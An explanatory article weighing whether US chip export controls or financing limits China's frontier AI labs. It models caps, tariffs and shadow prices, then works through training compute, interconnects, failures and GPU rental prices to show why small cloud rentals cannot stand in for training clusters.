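# Chips or Money: What Limits China's Frontier AI Labs, and Why Small Cloud Rentals Do Not Replace Training Clusters

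## The labs, the chip controls and the disagreement

China's frontier AI labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, train the country's most capable general-purpose AI models. They have far less computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China. Observers disagree on whether those restrictions are the main constraint on the labs, or whether the labs couldn't afford many more chips anyway. People in this debate usually call computing power "compute" and measure it in chips, chip-hours or total calculations performed.

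In a New York Times story of 20 November 2026 on the finances of Chinese AI, Logan Wright, a partner at the research firm Rhodium Group, said that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*). *屋漏偏逢連夜雨 紐時：大陸發展AI雄心正遭遇資金困境* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Times story by 聯合新聞網, reports that his chief concern was the mismatch between revenue and capital expenditure (capex), which he thought worse in China than in the United States. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for an AI company mostly means data centres and the chips inside them.

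DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a meeting in May that computing power was the biggest constraint and that the main gap with the United States was in access to resources, not technical know-how, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript to 李 and 温 (2026) for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily. DeepSeek did not reply to the reporters' questions.

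The two men were answering slightly different questions. Liang described the gap as he saw it in May, while Wright was looking years ahead and spoke just after Washington announced that it would tighten the controls further. Each side also concedes part of the other's case. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* (2026), which Wright co-wrote, names shortages of both chips and finance, and Stan quotes Liang as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

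### Two kinds of developer

The first group is the hyperscalers, large technology companies that run their own clouds. In China these are chiefly Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok. They pay for AI largely with money from other businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, along with bank loans and share sales. Alibaba also designs its own chips. For these companies a language model is one product among many, and the data centre that trains it can also serve cloud customers or rank videos.

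Independent labs have no such business to support them. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax. DeepSeek relied for years on money from Liang's hedge fund, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes, and turned outside investors away. It has since completed its first fundraising round, at a valuation of roughly $52 billion, according to Reuters. Moonshot has raised billions from private investors, while Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public.

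Alongside private investment, Beijing launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over eighteen months, according to Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Meanwhile, the share of Chinese venture deals, by value, that involved a foreign investor had fallen from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. It is less clear how much of the state's money will reach the companies that train the largest models. Rhodium Group expects the more aggressive state investments to keep favouring chips over frontier labs.

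The hyperscalers Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent hold stakes in several of the leading independent labs, and the labs buy much of their compute from the hyperscalers' clouds. A chip shortage at a hyperscaler can therefore leave a lab that owns few chips short of compute, and a fall in the hyperscaler's profits can reduce what it invests in the lab.

Most of the leading Chinese models also have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. This spreads the models quickly, but DeepSeek's licence lets companies run a copy on their own servers without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek sells businesses access to the model on its own machines. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) counts open models among the reasons Chinese labs earn so little,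 and reports that Moonshot and Alibaba are seeking a share of the revenue from large users of their models. Liang told his investors that openness does not reduce DeepSeek's income as long as it prices its service modestly, because outside hosts cannot match its costs.

### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need, nearly all of which is multiplying and adding numbers in large tables. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one calculation on numbers with a decimal part. Developers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, can do at most about 1,000 trillion (10^15) FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers.

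To train a language model, chips pass a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next piece. They compare the predictions with the actual text, then work backwards to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjust every parameter slightly. A large run repeats these steps over trillions of pieces of text. No single chip could hold a frontier model or finish the training in a useful time, so thousands of chips divide the work and exchange partial results at every step. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters almost as much as the speed of the chips.

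Inference, or serving, is the use of a finished model to answer people. The chips run only the forward half of the training loop, but they repeat it for every piece of text the model produces, reading the active parameters from memory each time. Memory speed often limits how fast they can generate long answers, so a chip that is mediocre at training can be quite good at inference if its memory is fast.

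Training and inference compete for chips because the same accelerator can do either job, but not both at once. Serving a popular model therefore leaves fewer chips for training its successor, unless the developer can buy or rent more. A lab also needs chips for experiments. Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama* summarises a New York Times report that an AI company must buy enough chips to build its models, more to test improvements, and more again to keep the service running for its users. Z.ai faced this problem soon after it listed in Hong Kong. It had told investors that it would spend most of the proceeds on improving its models, mainly by buying chips. A few weeks later it was looking for partners to share compute with and apologising to users who had complained.

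Chinese chips relieve some of this pressure. Some companies were already running their models on accelerators from Huawei and other Chinese makers while keeping Nvidia chips for training, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Training has begun to move to Chinese chips too. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said his company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

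Analysts usually measure mixed stocks of chips in H-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H-series GPUs that would have the same capacity. The measure is ambiguous unless the model is named, because the H series runs from the H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to the H200, and the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's peak calculating speed. Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, counts in H100 equivalents. Liang put DeepSeek's compute at 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards, but 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, gives the figure without a model number. Even when the model is named, the measure usually compares only calculating speed and leaves out memory, links and software.

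### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It rates chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For the H100 that is 1,000 times 16, or about 16,000, and the H200 has the same rating with faster memory. The main steps were these:

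- October 2022. On 7 October BIS imposed licence requirements on the most powerful AI chips, on computers that contain them and on some of the equipment for making advanced chips, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) sets out. The limit for chips combined calculating speed with the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia could go on selling China versions with slower links, such as the H800.

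- October 2023. BIS dropped link speed as a test and adopted performance density, which relates a chip's TPP to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. This caught the H800. The new rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* presents as an update of those of 2022, also stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through affiliates abroad.

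- December 2024. BIS turned to China's own chip industry with a package that it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Among other things the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator and that Chinese chip designers need as much as Nvidia does.

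- January to May 2025. The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) records. BIS warned at the same time that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law.

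- April to July 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July the government reversed itself, and Nvidia announced that it expected to receive the licences.

- January 2026. For the H200 and weaker chips, BIS replaced a presumption that it would refuse a licence with a review of each case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

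- November 2026. A rule in force from 19 November extends the controls to remote access, the use over a network of chips that stand in another country. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s or H200s by the reckoning in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

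When BIS loosened its chip export rules in January 2026, it kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese lab could therefore hope to receive H200s in Beijing but had little chance of receiving them at its own data centre in Malaysia. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time. Rhodium Group dates the H200 shipments from August, seven months after the rule.

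Renting chips abroad had filled part of the gap. The 2023 rules banned the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered a foreign data centre that owned the chips and sold time on them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose far out of proportion to the size of their economies. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules always covered such rentals.

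By late November 2026 the supply of H200s was in doubt too. 聯合新聞網 reported that Nvidia had announced it would stop exporting chips to China. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the new measures, together with American efforts to stop Chinese labs from training on the outputs of US models, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. He said developers were worried but not yet depressed. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that they expected Chinese labs to depend increasingly on domestic chips.

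## How to tell a chip limit from a money limit

Suppose a lab wants as many chips as it can get. It has a budget of B dollars, each chip costs p dollars, and export rules let suppliers sell it at most K chips. The lab can afford B/p chips, so it gets either B/p or K, whichever is smaller. If B/p is smaller, money is the limit, and looser export rules would not get the lab more chips. If K is smaller, chips are the limit, and a bigger budget would not help.

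The Chinese government also affects K. Its regulators have unofficially discouraged companies from buying second-rate Nvidia chips, and have at times blocked imports, to promote domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*.

Economists measure how tight a limit is by its shadow price, the gain from loosening it by one unit. Suppose a chip costs $40,000. A lab that is short of money can buy 25 more chips with an extra $1 million, but gains none from permission to buy one more. If a lab has already bought all the chips it is allowed, the extra $1 million adds no chips, and the permission adds one.

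### A second, dearer source

Labs can often get chips beyond the cap by paying more, for example to resellers who smuggle them in. Tom Hwang, an economist in the Canadian government, argues in *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* that any trade barrier has this effect. The wider the gap between prices inside and outside the barrier, the greater the gain from getting around it.

In this invented example, suppliers can legally sell 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, and resellers offer another 5,000 at $60,000. The table shows what a lab would get with each of three budgets if it were the only buyer.

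| Budget | Chips bought | Chips it could buy at $40,000 with no cap | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 7,500 | 7,500 | none |
| $550 million | 12,500 | 13,750 | none |
| $1 billion | 15,000 | 25,000 | $300 million |

With $300 million, the lab runs out of money before it reaches the cap, so the control does not reduce how many chips it buys. With $1 billion, it buys every chip on offer for $700 million and has $300 million that it cannot use, so chips are the limit.

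The lab with $550 million is harder to classify. It spends $400 million on all the legal chips it can buy and the remaining $150 million on 2,500 more expensive ones from resellers. Money is the immediate limit, because another $60,000 would buy another chip, while a larger supply at the resellers' price would not help. But the control still leaves the lab with 1,250 fewer chips than it could otherwise buy, and making up the difference would take another $75 million. Loosening the cap a little would also help, because one more legal chip would save the lab $20,000, a third of the resellers' price.

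A binding constraint is usually defined as the only limit that, if loosened alone, would let a lab do more. Neither chips nor money fits that definition for the $550 million lab, because loosening either one helps. People who ask which limit binds may also have different questions in mind. A potential lender wants to know what the lab would do with another dollar, which is buy chips, while someone judging the export controls wants to know how many chips the lab would have without them.

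A tariff falls hardest on labs that are short of money, unlike a cap, which limits labs that have plenty. The January 2026 policy put a 25% charge on the chips it allowed. If that raised the legal price in the example from $40,000 to $50,000, the $1 billion lab would still buy all 15,000 chips. The $550 million lab would drop to about 10,800, and the $300 million lab would drop from 7,500 to 6,000.

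Hwang says that economists generally prefer charges to quantity limits because charges leave less profit for smugglers, but he thinks a 25% charge is far too low when buyers in restricted markets will pay several times the normal price. He also wants economists to model how the controls affect the whole AI industry. A reader who replied to his essay doubted that the data for such a model exist, since outsiders know little about which Chinese companies rent which chips, how much smugglers bring in or how easily buyers can switch to substitutes.

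### Signs of each limit

Outsiders cannot observe a lab's shadow prices, so they have to infer them from its behaviour. Development economists face a similar problem when they ask what holds back growth in a poor country. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments to address the constraint with the largest shadow price first. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) turned this approach into a method in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, and Santos and Hani list its four tests in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. If something is the binding constraint, its price should be high, activity should rise when it becomes easier to get, people should be trying to get around the shortage, and those who need little of it should do better than those who need a lot. Santos and Hani add that the result is always relative, because a factor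 binds only if it is scarcer than the factors used alongside it.

The clearest sign of a chip limit is unspent cash. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco used a similar test on El Salvador. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise, so they concluded that a lack of savings was not holding the country back. A lab that raises money and cannot turn it into chips is in a similar position, and DeepSeek has reportedly had trouble spending its money. Wang finds that funding for younger AI companies is arriving faster than the industry can absorb it. But unspent cash is weak evidence by itself, because an unprofitable company needs a reserve to pay its staff.

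A high price is another sign that chips are scarce. In November 2026, sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, were asking nearly $3 million for Nvidia's DGX B300 server, about eight times the American price, according to 聯合新聞網. The asking price had risen fivefold since the start of the year, so if the American price stayed the same, the Chinese premium was only about 60% in January. These are asking prices in a small market, and they include compensation for the risk of smuggling, but a premium this large is hard to explain unless some buyers have money and cannot get chips another way.

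A chip shortage can look like a money shortage because it raises prices. Suppose Chinese labs have a total of $1.5 billion to spend, only 15,000 chips are available, and bidding pushes the price up to $100,000 per chip. Any one lab could get more chips if it had more money. But if a state fund gave every lab 10% more, the price would rise to $110,000 and the labs would still get 15,000 chips in total. The labs as a group are therefore limited by chips, even though each one is short of money. An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, considers a similar possibility for the world market, in which factories already make all the advanced chips they can and Chinese demand only raises prices. Liang's remark that DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models could therefore reflect a chip shortage that has raised prices.

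Idle chips can be a sign of either limit. If a lab could lawfully use them but can't pay for them, the limit is money. The spare capacity in Southeast Asian data centres since Washington cut off Chinese customers points to US controls. Chips can also end up with the wrong companies. *Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, calls China's allocation of AI chips among companies inefficient.

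The best evidence comes from cases where one limit changes and the other stays roughly the same, such as when a lab raises money. In January 2026 Z.ai and MiniMax raised more than $1 billion between them in Hong Kong share sales, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. If money had been their only limit, their shortage of compute should have eased as they spent it. Instead, several executives feared afterwards that the main bottleneck was now compute and power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's $1 billion AI IPO week highlights the limits of capital*, and Z.ai was looking for partners to share compute only weeks later. That fits a chip limit, although a few weeks is little time to order and install servers.

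If chips are the limit, spending should rise when chip supply does. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capex drifted down in 2025 because the company had difficulty getting AI chips. Rhodium contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which has its own chips and more access to data centres abroad. In 2026, supplies from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose and access to H200s seemed to be getting easier. Rhodium expects AI capex at the 13 listed companies it surveyed to grow by 103% this year, after 33% in 2025. This is good evidence that chips were holding back the largest companies in 2025, though chip counts would be better evidence, because spending also rises when the same chips cost more.

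Supply also fell. Z.ai has reportedly delayed model releases since losing access to some rented chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Losing chips would not affect a lab that was only short of money and could never afford to rent them. But a lab like the $550 million one already uses all the cheap chips it can get, so it would have to pay more to replace any it lost.

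Attempts to get by with fewer chips are much less informative. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that American companies also constantly look for efficiency within fixed compute budgets. A lab short of chips and a lab short of money both have reason to save compute, so efficient models show that compute is scarce but not why. A lab that gets more out of each chip would also still gain from having more of them.

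### How each limit feeds the other

The simple model treats the budget as fixed, but a lab's budget next year depends partly on its chips this year.

A chip shortage may make it harder for a lab to raise money. The independent labs are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. A lab that cannot get enough chips may release weaker models, or release them late.

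There is some evidence that investors react to a lab's standing against its rivals. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the largest share-price falls were at other Chinese labs, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But this was a reaction to a new competitor, so it doesn't show how investors would treat a lab that fell behind because it lacked chips.

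A chip shortage can also leave a lab short of money, because each customer it turns away is lost revenue that could have helped to pay for chips. When Z.ai released GLM 4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and the company limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of the earlier daily number, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. Hindustan Times reported that by August 2026 some of ByteDance's video clips were taking ten hours to process and K3 had a long waiting list. These queues do not prove that the controls are to blame, though, since a lab that couldn't afford more chips would have queues too.

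The invented lab with $550 million shows how the feedback can hide the cap that caused it. Suppose that investors and customers provide $40,000 next year for every chip the lab has this year. Without the cap, the lab would have 13,750 chips and a budget of $550 million every year. With the cap, it has 12,500 chips in the first year, so its next budget is $500 million, which buys about 11,700 chips. Its budget then falls to $467 million and its chips to about 11,100. Over time the lab shrinks towards 10,000 chips and $400 million a year, and it almost stops buying from resellers.

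In a later year, the lab's accounts would show no unspent cash and few expensive purchases. Someone who looked only at those accounts would correctly conclude that the lab was short of money, but would miss that the cap started the decline. The $40,000 price per chip is an arbitrary assumption, and a lab with patient investors or a profitable parent company would decline more slowly or not at all. Still, the example shows why a weak balance sheet alone cannot settle how much the controls matter.

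Money also affects how many chips a company can get. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Hindustan Times reports that they have priority for the best Chinese ones. Smaller labs have much worse prospects. K therefore differs between companies, and a rich company can increase its own by buying early.

### Why the answer changes with time

A share sale can double a lab's cash in a day, while a chip factory takes years to build. If the US government suddenly cuts off a source of chips, companies that were using it will be short of chips in the following months, however much money they have. Over several years the supply can grow, and companies then have to keep finding money for new chips.

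Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco describe a similar change in the Dominican Republic. Its economy grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms. As it grew, other weaknesses, such as poor institutions, did more harm, and a banking crisis ended the growth in 2002. In the same way, better access to chips would make money the tighter limit for Chinese AI. There are already signs of this. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu turned negative in the first half of 2026 as their spending rose, according to Rhodium Group. This is the best reason to take Wright's view of the long run seriously.

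An export licence only gives a buyer permission to build. In *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, David Yu of New York University argues more generally that financing contracts decide whether anyone actually builds (Yu, 2026). He points to a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that stalled over payment guarantees and the amount of power it would need. His argument works best for places that already have permission to buy chips. In the model, a larger K does not help a buyer whose budget was already the limit. Chinese labs often lack permission to buy chips as well.

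It is also possible that chips will remain the tighter limit for a long time. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts GPT-4's training at about 25,000 GPUs and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. If China's chip supply grows more slowly than that, it will fall further behind what frontier training needs. More money can't easily speed up the supply. According to Hindustan Times, SMIC cannot make up for its inefficient production by spending more, because American rules also limit how much of the less advanced chipmaking equipment it can buy. The state funds that favour chips over labs face the same obstacle.

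Weak demand could keep spending down even if a company had both cash and a chip supplier, because it might decide that more chips would not pay for themselves. From outside, its unspent cash would look just like the result of a chip limit. Chinese businesses spend less than a tenth as much on software as American ones, according to the same Hindustan Times article, and investors in China have tended to punish companies for spending heavily on AI. The queues for Chinese AI services suggest that demand isn't the main problem at current prices, but a company considering chips that cost several times the American price may reasonably decide that demand is too weak to justify them.

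The model also counts only chips, but labs care about the AI models they can make with them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculates how many catalogued improvements in AI methods researchers could have developed under various limits on compute. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Even doubling a limit would make relatively little difference. If that is right, an extra chip is worth much less to a lab inventing a new method than to one training a large model. One limit the paper describes would allow a developer only five H100s, which is enough for some useful research but not for frontier training.

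## Why a small cloud rental is not a frontier training cluster

Many cloud companies rent out eight-H100 servers by the hour. To train a frontier model, a lab needs thousands of GPUs that work as a single machine for months. Renting many small servers separately does not provide that, because the servers usually lack fast links to one another and the lab can't count on keeping them.

### How long a training run takes

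An H100 does not reach its peak speed in training. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests in which the chip reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP per second when it was only multiplying large matrices. A real training run is slower because the chips also wait for data and for each other. The calculations below assume 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful FLOP per second for each H100, about 40% of the peak.

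A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is somewhat larger than the ones that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about the size that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Eight H100s perform 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so the smaller run would take them about 1.6 × 10^10 seconds, or 495 years.

| Number of H100s | Run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
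|---|---|---|
| 8 | 495 years | 4,950 years |
| 750 | 5.3 years | 53 years |
| 10,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 20,000 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 14 days | 145 days |

The table's 750-H100 cluster is close to the size at which the November 2026 rule begins to require a licence. The table makes the large clusters look faster than they are, because it is calculated as if 100,000 chips ran as efficiently as eight.

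Newer chips shorten all these times. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system reached a record 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per GPU when training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. That is about four times the rate assumed here, but it is the manufacturer's own benchmark result, and a run of several months would probably be slower. Even at the record speed, eight of these GPUs would need about 120 years for the smaller run.

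### Splitting a model across chips

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of text. Each copy computes its own gradients, one correction for each parameter. The copies have to average their gradients before they update, or they would become different models.

Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. In a common version, the chips form a ring, and each one passes pieces of its gradients to the next, which adds its own. The totals then travel around the ring again. Each chip sends about twice the size of the gradients at every training step.

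Data parallelism alone fails once a model is too big for one chip. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Training also needs memory for the gradients and for the running averages used to compute updates. Developers therefore divide the model across chips as well as the data.

Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer. Every chip multiplies its own slice, and the chips combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A model has dozens of layers, so this exchange happens dozens of times in each step. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each chip or server a few whole layers. The first one passes its results to the second and starts on the next small piece of the batch. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data than tensor parallelism, but some chips idle while the pipeline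 fills and empties.

Large runs combine these methods. Meta used all of them, and also split long texts across chips, to train the biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Engineers put the method that sends the most data on the fastest links, so they usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, run the pipeline between servers and use data parallelism for the rest.

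Slower links can change the design of the model itself. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which have slower links, and Avraham and colleagues explain that this led DeepSeek to leave out tensor parallelism. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek also limited how many servers each piece could pass through. Those choices made the H800's links good enough for a large dedicated cluster, but they would not have made an ordinary cloud network good enough.

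### Why the slowest link sets the pace

The table shows how long it takes to send 140 GB of gradients over different links. That is the size of the gradients for a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. Each time is calculated for a single transfer at the link's full speed.

| Link | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside an eight-H100 server | 900 GB/s per GPU | 0.16 seconds |
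| Network between servers in a dedicated cluster | 3.2 Tbit/s per server | 0.35 seconds |
| Ordinary cloud Ethernet | 10 Gbit/s per server | 112 seconds |
| Home internet upload | 60 Mbit/s | 5.2 hours |

NVLink is Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. The cluster figure assumes that each of the eight GPUs in a server has its own 400 Gbit/s network connection. Nvidia's newest systems double both speeds and extend NVLink from one server to a rack of 72 GPUs.

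Suppose one server takes 80 seconds to process a batch of about 600,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for this 70-billion-parameter model. Eight servers in a dedicated cluster could split the batch, calculate for 10 seconds each and exchange gradients in about a third of a second, finishing almost eight times as fast. Over 10 Gbit/s Ethernet, the same eight servers would calculate for 10 seconds and then spend 112 seconds on the exchange. They would take longer than one server working alone, and the second trip round the ring would add to the delay.

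Engineers reduce some of this delay by sending data while the chips calculate, but 10 seconds of calculation can overlap with at most 10 of the 112 seconds of traffic. Spreading the batch over more servers makes the mismatch worse, because each server has less to calculate but the gradients stay the same size. Every copy of the model also needs the finished average before it can continue, so if one server in a thousand has a slow connection, the other 999 sit idle until its data arrive.

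Ethernet can be fast, and many dedicated clusters use it. But the routing on an ordinary network can send several large streams of data down the same cable while others stand empty. NVIDIA, which sells an alternative, says this reduces the usable speed for mixture-of-experts training in particular. Jobs can lose speed even on fast networks between servers, such as InfiniBand. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a blog post from a company that sells software for managing GPU clusters, cites a performance loss of up to 43% when the same training job runs over InfiniBand instead of NVLink.

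Some cheaper rented H100 servers lack NVLink and connect their GPUs through PCIe, the standard expansion slots in a computer, at about 64 GB per second. GMI Cloud, which offers both types, warns in *How much does it cost to rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs* of severe bottlenecks when communication-heavy work uses more than two to four GPUs.

Chinese chips have a similar weakness. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that Huawei's network for its Ascend chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink. They also found that Chinese chips were spread across dozens of developers. Together, the chips could in theory perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for twenty training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but no single developer had them all in one place.

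### Failures and checkpoints

Because all the chips work in step, one broken GPU can stop the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 paper on the model. Faulty GPUs or memory caused most of them.

That rate is one interruption per GPU in nearly six years. A single eight-GPU server would run for almost nine months between failures, while a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. Newer figures suggest that failures increase more slowly than the number of chips. *Clockwork.io Introduces A New Class of Fault Tolerance* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to deal with such failures, cites Meta research that found 7.9 hours between failures at 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours at 16,384. The larger cluster had sixteen times as many GPUs but failed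 only about four times as often.

To limit how much work a failure destroys, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a full copy of the model and the state of the training. After a failure they replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and takes 5 minutes to restart. Each failure then wastes about 10 minutes on average, half of it restarting and half repeating work. The run loses about 6% of its time if a failure happens every three hours, and a third if one happens every half hour.

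Google DeepMind simulated chip failures in larger clusters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year, a higher rate than Meta recorded, and that each failure takes out a whole group of chips. With 150,000 chips, a conventional run did useful work 72% of the time, or 88% if it could continue on the remaining chips. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 18% and 40%. The researchers call their chip counts arbitrary, so the simulation is better evidence of the trend than of exact losses in a real cluster.

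Operators of dedicated clusters keep spare servers ready and use software that finds faults and restarts the training run. A lab that rents machines by the hour may have to look for a replacement for a failed machine when none are available. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that GPUs of all types rented by the hour had sold out, and that customers were keeping the ones they had.

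### Hourly hire, reserved contracts and the bill

With hourly rental, also called on-demand, a customer gets whatever machines are free and can return them at any time. The provider doesn't promise that more will be available tomorrow or that the machines will be close together on the same fast network. Under a reserved contract, which runs for months or years, the provider sets machines aside and the customer pays for the whole period, whether or not it uses them. Amazon also offers an option in between, in which customers book and pay for blocks of GPUs in advance. These blocks cost $5.97 an hour per H100 in October 2026, according to an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

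GPU rental prices have risen this year. The hourly rate for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October and now charges $9.50 for the newer B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The H200's rental price rose 160% between January and October, against 35% for the H100, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

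At $2.74 an hour, the bills for H100s would be roughly these:

| Use | GPUs and time | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting an existing model | 8 for a week | $3,700 |
| Serving a model to users | 8 for a year | $192,000 |
| A research project | 256 for a month | $510,000 |
| Training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 for 145 days | $95 million |
| Training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 145 days | $950 million |

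A given run costs the same however many GPUs share it, so eight H100s would also cost $95 million over their 495 years. But providers that set aside 10,000 GPUs usually want a long commitment. If the lab had to rent them for a full year, it would pay about $240 million, although it could use the other seven months for experiments or for serving customers. These sums leave out the trials before the successful run.

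Small rentals in China do not seem to cost more than elsewhere. In October, a buyer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month per server for 16 to 32 H100 servers, according to *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*, a bulletin from the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 15 yuan per GPU-hour, or a little over $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. In September, the company's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported a buyer in south China who would pay up to 134,000 yuan a month for an H200 server. That is about $3.30 per GPU-hour, well below what Nebius charges for an H200.

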